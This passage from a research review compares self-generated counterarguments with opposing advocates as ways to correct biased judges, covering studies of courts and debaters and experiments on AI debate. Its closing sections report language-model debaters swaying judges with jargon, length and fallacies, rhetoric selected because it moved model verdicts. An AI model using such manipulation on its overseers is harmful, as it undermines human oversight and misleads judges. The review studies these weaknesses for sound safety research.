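*Subjective Experiences versus Content of Information in the Construction of Attitude Judgments* (Wänke, Bless and Biller, 1996) used this design to study ease of generation. Writers produced either three or seven arguments for or against public transport, and each reader read one writer's arguments. Readers were more persuaded by seven arguments than by three, as expected if they were responding to content. Writers were more persuaded after producing three than seven, because seven were harder to find.

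The same reversal appeared in two later experiments. People wrote or read either two or ten reasons for helping others, and a confederate then asked them for help. Writing two reasons worked better than any other condition, including reading ten. Whether self-generated arguments beat supplied ones therefore depends partly on how many the experimenter asks for. Siebert and Siebert's writers had to produce at least three, which is not many but may have felt like many to people who knew little about firefighting.

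Yoking, in which each reader gets the arguments another participant wrote, has limits as a test of the two routes. Writers' arguments suit their own beliefs and may not suit the reader's, so a writer's advantage can come from fit as well as from authorship. Readers also get only what an ordinary participant could think of, so the design cannot show the value of an opponent who knows more. And readers who know that another participant wrote the arguments have no reason to suspect a motive. Adding a group that believed an advocate had written the same arguments would directly measure how much an interested source weakens their effect.

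In Davies (1997), *Belief Persistence after Evidential Discrediting*, people either wrote or read explanations for an outcome, and some then learned that the evidence for the outcome was false. Among these, people who had written their own explanations went on believing in the outcome more than those who had read supplied ones. The gap remained in a second experiment, which addressed differences in content by giving readers explanations that people judged better than the ones participants wrote. When the evidence was not discredited, writers and readers did not differ.

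Writing an explanation seems to have made a belief harder to change later, but no stronger at first. In a third experiment, people who had written explanations thought of fewer reasons against the outcome than people who had read them, which may be why. A judge who has worked out a case for the wrong answer may therefore find it especially hard to produce objections, and would need an opponent more than a judge who has only read the case. Similarly, a judge who thinks of a specious objection might keep believing it longer after an advocate refutes it than if someone else had raised it.

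These results are compatible with Siebert and Siebert's. Davies's participants explained an outcome they had been told was true, which is easy, while the participants who wrote about firefighters had to argue against what they had come to believe. Self-generated arguments seem to have strong effects when people can produce them easily, which many judges cannot do when the arguments go against their own view.

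### Preparing to argue the other side

Some experiments help assess the value of combining the two routes, because everyone receives the same arguments and only some people prepare to produce their own. Greenwald (1969), in *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, asked students whether college education should be general or specialized. He then told 50 of them that they would have to write essays for one side, which he had chosen arbitrarily. Before writing, they judged ten short arguments, five for each side, as valid or invalid. Another 48 students judged the same arguments without expecting to write.

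Greenwald scored each student's judgments from −10, if they all favored general education, to +10, if they all favored specialized education. Among students who expected no essay, those who preferred specialized education scored 5.4 points higher than those who preferred general education. The gap was 8.0 points among students who expected to defend their own view. Among those who expected to argue against it, the gap was 1.7 points, not significantly different from zero. In the worked model's terms, preparing to argue the other side seems to make people give opposing arguments more weight.

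Greenwald concluded that expecting to argue against one's own view makes people impartial. However, whatever their initial opinion, students judged arguments more favorably when the arguments supported the side they expected to defend. For students assigned to the side they disagreed with, this new bias may have cancelled their old one. That would look like impartiality without making them better at separating sound arguments from specious ones. Greenwald also warned that the effect may apply only to arguments people have not already learned to reject.

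Thinking of new arguments can also make people forget arguments they were given. In *Explanation can cause Forgetting* (Soares and Storm, 2017), people studied arguments on several issues and then tried to think of new arguments on some of them. On those issues, they later recalled fewer of the arguments they had studied. A judge who searches for new objections after hearing an opponent may therefore forget some of the opponent's arguments. This matters more if the judge has to weigh everything again at the end than if the opponent's arguments have already changed the judge's opinion.

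### Results of the direct comparisons

The table lists experiments that compared producing arguments with receiving them. It also includes Brenner and colleagues' experiments, which tested the two separately and were the only ones to compare people's answers with a known outcome, the jury's actual vote.

| Study | Who supplied the arguments | Outcome | Which route did better | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
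| Siebert and Siebert, 2023 | Researchers | Return to the opinion held before a false report | Reading | Argument quality differed, readers also had to think of more arguments, and writers had an example |
| Brenner and colleagues | Parties to a lawsuit | Predicted jury votes | Both reduced bias, in separate experiments | No experiment compared them, and people rated the missing side without writing arguments |
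| Wang | Simulated forum members | Extremity of opinion | Arguing with the opponent | People working alone first defended their own view |
| Janis and King, 1954 | Another participant giving a talk | Attitude change | Producing | Speakers defended a position assigned to them |
| King and Janis, 1956 | A prepared text | Attitude change | Producing | Improvising also took more effort |
| Watts, 1967 | A prepared text | Persistence of attitude change | Producing | Writers may have become more involved in the topic |
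| Little | A prepared text | Attitude change | Neither, except when people also had instructions to counterargue | The exception was unexpected |
| Miller and Wozniak | A lecturer | Attitude change | Producing | Students could choose arguments that suited them |
| McGuire and Papageorgis, 1961 | Researchers | Resistance to a later attack | Reading | People had little practice at defending the beliefs |
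| Wänke and colleagues | Other participants, by yoking | Attitude change | Depends on the number of arguments | Arguments suited the writers better than the readers |
| Davies | Researchers | Belief in a discredited outcome | Written explanations lasted longer | People explained an outcome and did not argue against their own view |

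## Evidence from advocates, courts and debating tournaments

Most participants in those comparisons were volunteers with little at stake. Lawyers, litigants and competitive debaters have stronger reasons to argue well. Courts and tournaments also separate parties, who argue for one side, from deciders, such as jurors and debate adjudicators, who choose between the sides. Many experiments blur these roles. The judge in a dispute is a decider, but some of the most detailed experiments are about parties.

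### Debaters who come to believe their own side

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) found in *Self-Persuasion* that debaters at international competitions came to believe more in whichever position they had to argue. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four tournaments, covering 19 motions. The tournaments assign sides at random, so a difference in belief between the sides must come from the assignment. Debaters have 15 minutes to prepare, without looking anything up, and then debate for about an hour.

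Just before and just after each debate, the debaters answered questions about the motion. They estimated the probability that a factual statement helpful to one side's case was true. For a motion regretting free movement within the European Union, one such statement concerned the share of British people who thought the Schengen Area did their country more harm than good. Debaters also estimated how likely the motion's supporters were to win most of the debates in other rooms, which kept confidence in their own skill out of the answer. They also divided money between a neutral charity and one connected to the motion.

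The researchers rewarded accurate answers to the two probability questions. A debater who gave a probability of *r* percent won a prize with probability 1 − (*R* − *r*/100)², where *R* is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Someone who answered 70% would win the prize 91% of the time if the statement was true and 51% of the time if it was false. Under this rule, debaters have the best chance of winning the prize if they report the probability they believe.

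| Measure | Gap between the two sides before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in facts that help the motion's supporters (points out of 100) | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Confidence that the supporters would win elsewhere (points out of 100, online tournaments only) | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| Donation to the charity on the supporters' side (steps on a nine-step scale) | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Across all the tournaments, the gaps in factual belief and confidence before the debate were each about a quarter of a standard deviation. The gap in donations was much smaller and not significant. None of the gaps changed significantly during the debate, although the study could have missed a modest narrowing.

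After the online debates, the debaters knew more of the case against them but were about as committed to their own side as before. On average, they could think of 3.5 arguments for the other side, up from 2.8, and the share of arguments that favored their own side fell from 57.0% to 54.5%.

Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros had no detectable effect on the bias. More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias in their factual beliefs, but just as much in their confidence. The adjudicators, mostly experienced debaters themselves, predicted a confidence gap of 7.7 points, close to the actual 7.2, so people in this community know about the bias and still have it.

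The debaters' beliefs moved toward the side they were randomly assigned to argue, so building a case for an answer made it seem more likely whether or not it was true. This is a concern for a judge thinking of using self-persuasion as a remedy. The effect was only about a fifth of the average in comparable laboratory studies, which Schwardmann and colleagues attribute partly to publication bias and to laboratory researchers choosing polarizing topics. Published experiments on self-persuasion may therefore exaggerate how far a judge would move.

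A judge's initial lean is more like the debaters' political views than their assigned positions, because nobody asks the judge to defend it. Before the debates, debaters whose politics fitted the motion rated the facts that helped its supporters 4.6 points more likely than other debaters did. Afterward the difference was 1.4 points, and a political gap in donations also shrank. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that disagreement persists when people have to keep defending it. If so, a judge's lean may be easier to correct. But the estimates are imprecise, and the drop in either measure could be due to chance.

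The adjudicators answered the same factual questions before the online debates, and their average answer lay between those of the two sides. They would have won the prize 69.3% of the time, compared with about 65.5% for the debaters. This shows the value of having no side to defend, but not that the adjudicators knew much, since answering 50% to every question would have won 75% of the time. The researchers did not ask the adjudicators again after the debates, so the results do not show whether hearing both sides made them more accurate.

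In the late 1990s, Budesheim and Lundquist ran debates in psychology courses in which some students argued for views they already held and others argued against their own. Students who defended their own view almost always kept it, while those who argued the opposite tended to change their minds. The tournaments had similar results and the same limitation. Arguing a case changed opinions, but the controversies had no agreed answer by which to judge whether the changes were improvements.

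### Litigants and lawyers

Bargaining researchers have found a similar bias among litigants. In a series of experiments, pairs of students took the roles of plaintiff and defendant, read 27 pages about a collision between a car and a motorcycle, and predicted how much a judge who had read the same pages had awarded. On average, plaintiffs' predictions were almost twice as high as defendants'. Students who learned their role only after reading showed no such bias, so the bias seems to come from reading with a side in mind.

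Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (*Creating Convergence*, 1997) tested a remedy on 98 MBA students, whose results counted toward their grades. Before negotiating, students in some pairs read that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, then listed the weaknesses in theirs. Each pair had 30 minutes to settle, and each party lost $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes the negotiation lasted.

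| | No list | Listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's prediction of the award minus the defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |
| Legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The list probably mattered more than the warning that came with it. In the group's earlier work, telling parties about the bias changed neither their predictions nor how often they settled. The parties expected the other side to be biased but thought they themselves were immune.

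Babcock and colleagues report the gap between the parties' predictions but not how close either prediction came to the actual award of $30,560. Listing weaknesses did not make the members of each pair agree. It removed only the systematic part of their disagreement, since the defendant was then as likely as the plaintiff to predict the higher award.

Writing out the opponent's case seems to work less well than listing the weaknesses in one's own. Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, which draws on an interview with George Loewenstein, reports that writing an essay about the other side's point of view did not reduce the bias, while listing the holes in one's own case "helped a bit". That phrase understates a rise in settlements from 65% to 96%. The article gives no figures for the essay, so it may have had a small effect or none.

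Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, conclude from the group's experiments that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively, which plausibly explains the difference. People listing weaknesses have to look at information they had skipped and admit that it counts against them. People writing an essay for the other side can fill it with arguments they don't accept, as seems to happen when people imagine being an opponent before writing. But the essay writers still stood to gain if their own side won. The tournament debaters had no comparable stake in the opposite side, and a judge has none either, so the essay's failure with litigants is weak evidence that it would fail with a judge.

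Legal training does not seem to protect people from bias toward the side they argue. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, had law students argue a mock Supreme Court case about insider trading in groups of three, with one student on each side and one as a justice. Of the 391 students, half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those who had argued against it. In most semesters, students had received their roles less than an hour earlier. Some also read a reminder that they were no longer advocates and should answer the survey as neutral observers. The gap was 26 points among students who read the reminder and 31 among other students who received their roles in class. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful effect.

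The students acting as justices heard both sides and defended neither, and 40% of them predicted a win for the government. That is about midway between the percentages for the two groups of advocates, so the justices seem to have been less biased. But the real Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so nobody can say which predictions were right.

In the bargaining experiments in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992), more biased parties had longer strikes. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) describes distortions in how legal actors interpret evidence, what they believe and how they judge their cases. Remedies for these biases may not work on a judge, for two reasons.

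First, the experimenters know which way a party's bias points, because the role creates it. An exercise that makes plaintiffs less optimistic about their case therefore usually helps, but nobody knows in advance which way a judge is wrong. Second, parties read the file looking for whatever supports them, so there are clearly weaknesses they have neglected and can list. A judge who has just heard an opponent describe the weaknesses of the answer the judge favors has fewer left to find.

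### What two advocates bring to the judge

The economic case for advocates is that each has a strong incentive to search for evidence. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested this with 104 first-year law students acting as attorneys in a criminal case. The students bought facts from the experimenter at a rising price, then chose which to pass on to the decider. The experimenters told some students to advance a client's interests, and these students expected to earn more if the client won. They told the others to help the court reach a fair decision. They also set the share of facts favoring a student's own side at 25%, 50% or 75% of those the student bought.

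Attorneys working for a client bought significantly more facts than attorneys working for the court only when just a quarter of the facts favored their client, averaging 24.5 to 27.5 facts compared with 19.0 to 21.5. They told the decider almost none of the facts that hurt their client. Pairs of opposing attorneys did not give the decider more distinct facts than other pairs, but they changed the balance between the two sides. In the table, the first number in each pair of numbers is the share of facts favoring the side with the weaker evidence, or the client's side where only one attorney had a client.

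| Whom the attorneys worked for | Balance presented when the facts found split 50–50 | Balance presented when the facts found split 25–75 |
|---|---|---|
| Both for the court | about 50–50 | about 25–75 |
| Each for a client | about 50–50 | about 36–64 |
| One for a client, one for the court | about 60–40 | about 33–67 |

Two opposing attorneys therefore reduced a three-to-one imbalance in the facts to less than two to one. Lind and colleagues point out that this helps if the facts found were, by chance, unrepresentative of all the facts, but otherwise makes a strong case look weaker than it is. An opponent will likewise work hardest when the known evidence favors the judge's lean.

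Diamond and Zeisel, in a 1977 review of the group's research, doubted that practicing lawyers would behave this way. The students had only one case each, but a lawyer with many cases may respond to bad news by seeking a settlement and working on something more promising. An AI debater that has to defend one answer to one question is more like the students.

### Deciders who expect one answer

The same research group studied whether opposing advocates help someone who already expects a particular verdict. In a 1972 experiment, Thibaut, Walker and Lind asked college students to decide whether a man who used force in a tavern brawl had acted in lawful self-defense. The evidence was 50 short statements of fact, half suggesting that his conduct was lawful and half that it was unlawful. Some students had first heard about a series of cases in which such conduct was usually unlawful, which led them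 to expect guilt.

One person read all 50 statements to some students. Other students heard a "prosecution" reader present the damaging statements and a "defense" reader present the favorable ones. Among students with no prior expectation, the method made no significant difference to the verdicts. Those who expected guilt found the man guilty significantly more often when one person read everything. The difference was largest partway through, after students had heard only the damaging statements.

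Both groups heard the same facts, so the result must come from who presented them. This is one of the few experiments to compare a partisan source with a neutral one while holding the content fixed. The partisan source countered the students' expectation better, although other experiments had suggested that distrust of interested sources would make an opponent less effective.

Diamond and Zeisel suggest that distrust of the advocates helped. Deciders may expect advocates to be biased and discount their facts, but accept the same facts less critically from a single reader who seems balanced. This explains the difference partway through, when discounting would have weakened the effect of the prosecution's facts. It explains the final verdicts less well, because discounting each side's 25 statements equally would leave the original expectation unchanged. Perhaps students who had discounted the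 prosecution's facts held less settled views when they heard the defense's facts.

In *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, Damaska objects that the experiment did not test deciders' ability to find the truth. The students had no reason to doubt the statements, so they never had to detect a false or misleading one. The researchers also had no independent standard for the right verdict, so the students who followed their own expectation may have been correct. A series of similar cases that mostly ended in guilt is some evidence about the next case.

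Damaska compares two trial systems and concludes that neither is clearly better at finding the truth. In much of continental Europe, the trial judge reads a file on the case beforehand and questions the witnesses. Such a judge forms an early theory and may then be more receptive to answers that fit it, which is a danger for anyone who investigates alone. A decider who listens to two advocates can keep an open mind for longer. But advocates leave out facts that neither wants to raise, skilled cross-examination can make reliable testimony look doubtful, and a passive decider cannot ask a question that would settle the matter.

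### Experts who contradict each other

Courts often rely on an opposing expert to expose weak scientific testimony. In 2008, Levett and Kovera tested whether this works by giving mock jurors a written trial transcript in which the quality of the defense expert's research varied. Some jurors also read testimony from a prosecution expert, who in one version criticized the defense expert's methods. If the opposing testimony helped jurors tell good research from bad, it should have damaged the flawed testimony more than the sound testimony.

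Jurors who read the opposing expert's testimony became more skeptical of expert testimony in general and more willing to convict, whether or not the defense expert's research was sound. In the worked model, the second expert lowered the weight jurors gave to sound and unsound testimony alike. An opponent who has this effect corrects jurors whom unsound testimony has misled, but also leads jurors to discount sound testimony.

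The experiment is more relevant to a judge than the ones on litigants, because jurors have no stake in the case and have to choose a verdict. It is also a hard test of whether an opponent's counterarguments can correct a judge, because most jurors know little about research methods and can't easily tell which expert's criticism is justified.

### Genuine dissenters and devil's advocates

Mill's preference for opponents who believe what they argue has some experimental support. In 2001, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found that people produced more and better solutions to a problem when they faced a genuine dissenter than when they faced a devil's advocate, who was only playing the part. In related work, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate tended to make people think of further support for their original view.

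People who face a dissenter are more like a judge than litigants are, because they have a view but no client. But the outcome measured was the quantity and quality of their ideas, not whether they reached a correct verdict. The dissenter's advantage over a devil's advocate may also be partly reasonable. Sincere disagreement is evidence that the majority may have missed something, whereas a devil's advocate, like a debater with an assigned side, would have objected anyway.

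Judges told to consider the opposite have to act as their own devil's advocates. If they treat the instruction as a formality, they may come away with more reasons for the view they already held, as people facing a role-played dissenter tended to. Babcock and colleagues may have avoided this problem when they told parties to list weaknesses, because the parties were asked for real flaws in their own case and reminded that a judge might see those flaws too.

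## Experiments on AI debate

Experiments on AI debate test the value of an opponent more directly than studies of courts do. Two advocates argue for opposite answers, the judge has no stake in either, and the experimenters know which answer is right. If the experimenters also ask for the judge's answer before the debate, they can count how many judges it corrects and how many it misleads.

According to a summary by Carro and colleagues, the first studies, two from 2022 by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Michael and colleagues then let the debaters read a text that the judges could not see, and debate beat consultancy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues also hid the text in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They found that debate helped weaker language models acting as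 judges, though human judges did better still. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate without a hidden text did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. An opponent therefore seems to help most by supplying facts that the judge lacks. But a comparison with judges who answer directly measures only the net gain in accuracy, not how many judges changed their minds in each direction.

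### Judges with opposing views of COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views of COVID-19 and 34 skeptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. As judges, they decided whether claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. They gave a verdict before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o. The AI systems could cite web pages, including misinformation, that the judges could not check. Judges could question both the debaters and the consultant.

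Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate helped mainstream judges and skeptics about equally, raising their accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1% and from 62.0% to 69.0%, respectively. Consultancy lowered the accuracy of mainstream judges from 63.4% to 55.9% but raised that of skeptics from 59.3% to 64.3%. Rahman and colleagues emphasize advantages of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for skeptics, but these are differences in final accuracy between debate and consultancy, not gains from debate. The difference for skeptics was not significant (p = 0.2).

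Skeptics and the other judges were almost equally likely to start with the wrong answer. The percentages that Rahman and colleagues report can be used to work out what happened to the judges who started with the wrong answer.

| Judges | Procedure | Began wrong, ended right | Began right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 36 of 83 (43%) | 20 of 149 (13%) |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 35 of 83 (42%) | 52 of 144 (36%) |
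| Skeptical | Debate | 38 of 82 (46%) | 23 of 134 (17%) |
| Skeptical | Consultancy | 44 of 90 (49%) | 33 of 131 (25%) |

Overall, debate corrected 45% of the judges who began wrong, and consultancy corrected 46%. Debate's advantage came entirely from misleading fewer of the judges who began right (15% against 31%).

In some consultancies, the consultant argued against the judge's initial answer and nobody argued the other side. When the consultant argued for the right answer to a judge who had chosen the wrong one, 62 of 83 judges (75%) changed their verdict. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had chosen the right one, 71 of 140 (51%) changed theirs. By the accuracy formula, an unanswered opponent who changes verdicts at these rates improves accuracy only if fewer than 60% of judges start with the right answer, compared with a threshold of about 75% for debate.

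In the worked model, the value of an opponent depended on how much more easily the other advocate could answer specious objections than sound ones. Comparing debates with these one-sided consultancies suggests that the other advocate prevented about 40% of the sound corrections and 70% of the mistaken ones. This large difference favors the truth, but some of it may come from the judges. Rahman and colleagues chose the 51 debate judges from the 68 consultancy judges, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well, and the debate judges had also practiced on consultancies. Their first verdicts were about as accurate as those in the consultancies, but they may have been better at resisting bad arguments.

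Confident judges were harder to correct. Debate corrected 62% of wrong judges who had rated their confidence below 40 out of 100, 50% of those between 40 and 70, and 33% of those above 70. Consultancy corrected 42% of the most confident group, but its advantage over debate could easily be due to chance.

Debate also made the judges' stated probabilities more accurate. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a stated probability and what turned out to be true, so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Before hearing any arguments, both groups did worse than that, with 0.272 for the debate judges and 0.266 for the consultancy judges. Afterward, the debate judges improved to 0.231, while the consultancy judges worsened to 0.335.

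### Judges with mistaken beliefs about technology

The dispute over supersonic flight comes from Carro and colleagues' experiments, which included 507 human judges and covered ten technologies, such as nuclear fusion and quantum computers. Judges first chose between a true and a false general statement about a technology, for example about whether anyone has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements. Those assigned to a debate read three short turns from each of two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. They could not ask the debaters questions.

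Debate raised accuracy significantly (p = 0.028), while consultancy did not. Two other groups read the same kind of debate and gave a verdict before a discussion, so their verdicts are a further test of debate alone.

| Group | Began wrong, ended right | Began right, ended wrong | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) | 41% to 58% |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 21 of 61 (34%) | 7 of 66 (11%) | 52% to 63% |
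| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 18 of 52 (35%) | 14 of 53 (26%) | 50% to 54% |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) | 51% to 49% |

Across all three debate groups, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, a smaller but more believable gain than the first group's alone. The first group's gain was large partly because more of its judges started out wrong and could be corrected. The groups that started near 50% gained eleven and four points, and neither gain was significant on its own. Debate corrected about a third of wrong judges in each group and misled 16% of right ones overall, close to the 15% in Rahman and colleagues' debates.

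Rahman and colleagues' debates corrected a larger share of wrong judges, 45% against 35%. Their judges could question the debaters, which Mercier's theory predicts will help, but the topics, debaters and judges also differed.

A mistaken general belief did not seem to make judges harder to correct. In the first group, debate corrected 13 of the 36 wrong judges who held the false general belief and 6 of the 18 who held the true one. Accuracy rose much more among judges with the false belief (from 20% to 44%, compared with 62% to 70% for the others) because more of them were wrong to begin with.

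It is less clear whether a correction spreads to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate on one dispute and then answered a different question about the same technology. For example, someone who had read about the American ban on supersonic flights might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. The group's accuracy was 51% before the debate and 58% after it, which is not reliably better than guessing.

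Carro and colleagues told each debater to argue in line with the general statement on its side, so that the two would not drift toward the same position. This rule probably made the truth easier to defend. The debater for the false statement about aviation policy had to deny that reliable supersonic aircraft existed, which the example of Concorde refutes. Without the rule, it could have accepted that Concorde flew and disputed only what the United States did about it. Experts had not checked the statements, so some of the answers marked as right may be debatable.

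### Objections that judges raise themselves

A search for papers published since 2025 found no AI debate experiment that asked judges to write counterarguments to their own view. Of the four conditions, experimenters have tested "opponent only" many times in AI debate, but not "both".

Rahman and colleagues came closest to testing self-generated counterarguments. After each round, judges had to write at least 50 characters interpreting or criticizing what they had read. Because this was required in both debate and consultancy, the experiment cannot show whether writing helped. Judges could also meet the requirement without writing a counterargument, for example by writing only that the argument was convincing.

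Consultancies in which the consultant agreed with the judge show roughly how well judges do without an opponent, because any objections had to come from the judges. Of the 90 judges in these consultancies who began wrong, 17 (19%) ended with the right answer. Of the 135 who began right, 14 (10%) ended with the wrong one. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 60.0% to 61.3%. When an opponent argued for the truth and nobody answered, about four times as large a share of wrong judges switched to the right answer.

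This comparison puts self-generated counterarguments at a disadvantage, because nobody told the judges to look for reasons they might be wrong, and the consultant kept giving them reasons they were right. A judge who had to list objections before hearing any advocate might do considerably better. When the consultant defended their error, skeptics corrected themselves more often than mainstream judges (13 of 47 against 4 of 43). Perhaps they distrusted the consultant, but Rahman and colleagues did not test this.

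### Discussion and voting after the debate

Carro and colleagues had 127 people discuss what they had read for three to ten minutes, in groups of two to four with a neutral coordinator. Discussion corrected six people and misled seven, so accuracy fell from 63.0% after the debate to 62.2%. Average confidence rose from 56 before the debate to 71 after the discussion, though some of that increase came from the debate.

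On puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, one person with the right answer usually convinces a group, because anyone can check the solution. Judges who disagree about whether an accident involved a commercial or a test flight cannot check the answer this way. Everyone in these groups had also already read the same debate, so the discussion gave them little new information.

Another 105 people had their discussion with two AI models, each arguing for one of the two statements. This was close to a second debate in which the judge could speak. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the difference was not significant.

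Counting votes seemed to work better than discussion. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three people who had independently judged the same debate and took the majority's answer. The majority was right in 43% of groups before the debate and 63% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised the figure after the debate to 65%. Majority voting alone should produce about this much improvement over a single judge, because three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time will have a correct majority 63% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy when most judges are wrong, so it can add to what a debate achieves but cannot make up for a debate that misleads most of its judges.

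### Language models as judges

Debate helped language models less reliably than it helped people. When Carro and colleagues gave models the same questions without assigning them a belief, most models already answered correctly.

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
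| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for the small open-source model Gemma-3-4B were significant. Debate can do little to improve a judge that starts above 90%, and a weak judge may not follow the arguments well enough to benefit.

Carro and colleagues created judges who started out wrong by instructing models to hold the false general belief. Debate made some of these judges less accurate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13% correct to 8% and GPT-5.2 from 17% to 6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4, raising its accuracy from 11% to 21% when it held a false belief but lowering it from 92% to 75% when it held a true one. In a debate, the judge always hears an advocate for its own side, and Claude Sonnet 4 seems to have accepted that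 advocate's arguments more readily than the opponent's.

These results resemble biased assimilation, but they may reflect instruction-following more than belief. The prompt instructed models to answer authentically from the assigned perspective, but also to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that stayed in character would look the same as one that failed to recognize the strength of an objection.

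Rahman and colleagues found larger benefits with model judges. GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B were right about 70% of the time after a debate on COVID-19 claims, as often as the human judges. GPT-4o reached 78.5% when it adopted a human participant's background and beliefs and the debaters knew what they were. Every kind of judge was more accurate after debate than after consultancy, by 19 points for Qwen2.5-7B.

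Differences in knowledge may explain why the studies disagree. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, asked whether a critic's arguments help a weaker model rate a stronger model's answers. According to Carro and colleagues, debate helped only when the debaters could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could. Carro and colleagues explain their own results similarly. Their model judges either knew the relevant facts or had instructions to disbelieve them, so the debate gave them few new facts.

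Discussion among models was also riskier than discussion among people. Carro and colleagues put three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel and gave two of them one general belief and the third the other. When the panel had to agree, accuracy fell from 49% after the debate to 44% after discussion. Without that requirement, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer switched to the right one 18% of the time. On panels that combined different models with different personas, judges who alone had the right answer kept it more often, and in panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. Either the mix of models or the personas could explain the improvement, because the panels varied both.

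### Rhetoric

A judge can also go wrong because one side argues in a more impressive style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using debates about four detective stories. One language model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and both had to stick to facts from the story. Each of the 369 judges read one debate but not the story.

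Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a weakness in human judgment. The rewritten side tied later arguments to the facts in its own opening, wrote at greater length, used technical jargon or relied on a logical fallacy. They rewrote the truthful side as often as the false one, so that the effect of style would not depend on which side was right.

Manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side with the manipulated arguments (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Judges chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when the first speaker had the manipulated arguments and 49.7% when the second speaker did, and 8.6 points is half that difference. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant on its own. When neither side's arguments were manipulated, judges chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time, so manipulation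 seems to have helped only the second speaker, although just 72 people read those debates.

Liu and colleagues regenerated only the manipulated side's turns and kept the opponent's turns from the original debate. Although the opponent's rebuttal came after the manipulated arguments, it had been written in response to the original ones, so it could not point out the new fallacies. An opponent that could respond to the manipulated arguments might have reduced their effect.

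Selection probably increased the 8.6-point effect. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it moved the verdict of at least one of six language models toward the manipulated side and moved none the other way. Otherwise they generated a new version. The figure therefore measures the effect of rhetoric that had already worked on some model, not ordinary rhetoric. It may still be the more relevant figure for debaters trained to win, because training also selects for rhetoric that works.

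After giving their verdicts, judges answered questions about bias. The 88 people (30%) who correctly named the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% among everyone else. Recognizing the manipulation may have protected them, but people who had already rejected a side may also have been more willing to call it biased. Nearly half of the judges who read an unmanipulated debate also reported noticing bias.

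The people who spotted the manipulated side were no more accurate than the others (52% against 51%). They discounted that side, even though it was truthful about half the time. Source derogation can also lead people to discount a truthful side.

Judges in Liu and colleagues' study were right only about 52% of the time, with or without manipulation, so the debates did little to help them find the culprit. The most confident judges were right less than half the time, but in Carro and colleagues' debates, judges who reported a confidence of at least 75 were right 74% of the time. Liu and colleagues did not ask for a verdict before the debate, so it is unknown how many wrong judges the debates corrected.

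Among the judges who explained their verdicts on a story about a missing necklace, 29 of the 34 who relied mainly on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who relied on something else, such as who had an opportunity to steal it. But the decisive clue in that story was physical. Relying on physical evidence did not help in another story, where 12 of the 19 judges who did so were right, compared with 31 of the other 41.

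### Speaking order

Liu and colleagues also found that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the unmanipulated debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. The researchers conclude that people favor the first speaker, but the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two. The same pattern could appear if the stories where it spoke second were harder to judge. Judges who explained their verdicts were right 72% and 66% of the time in the two stories where the truthful side spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the other two.

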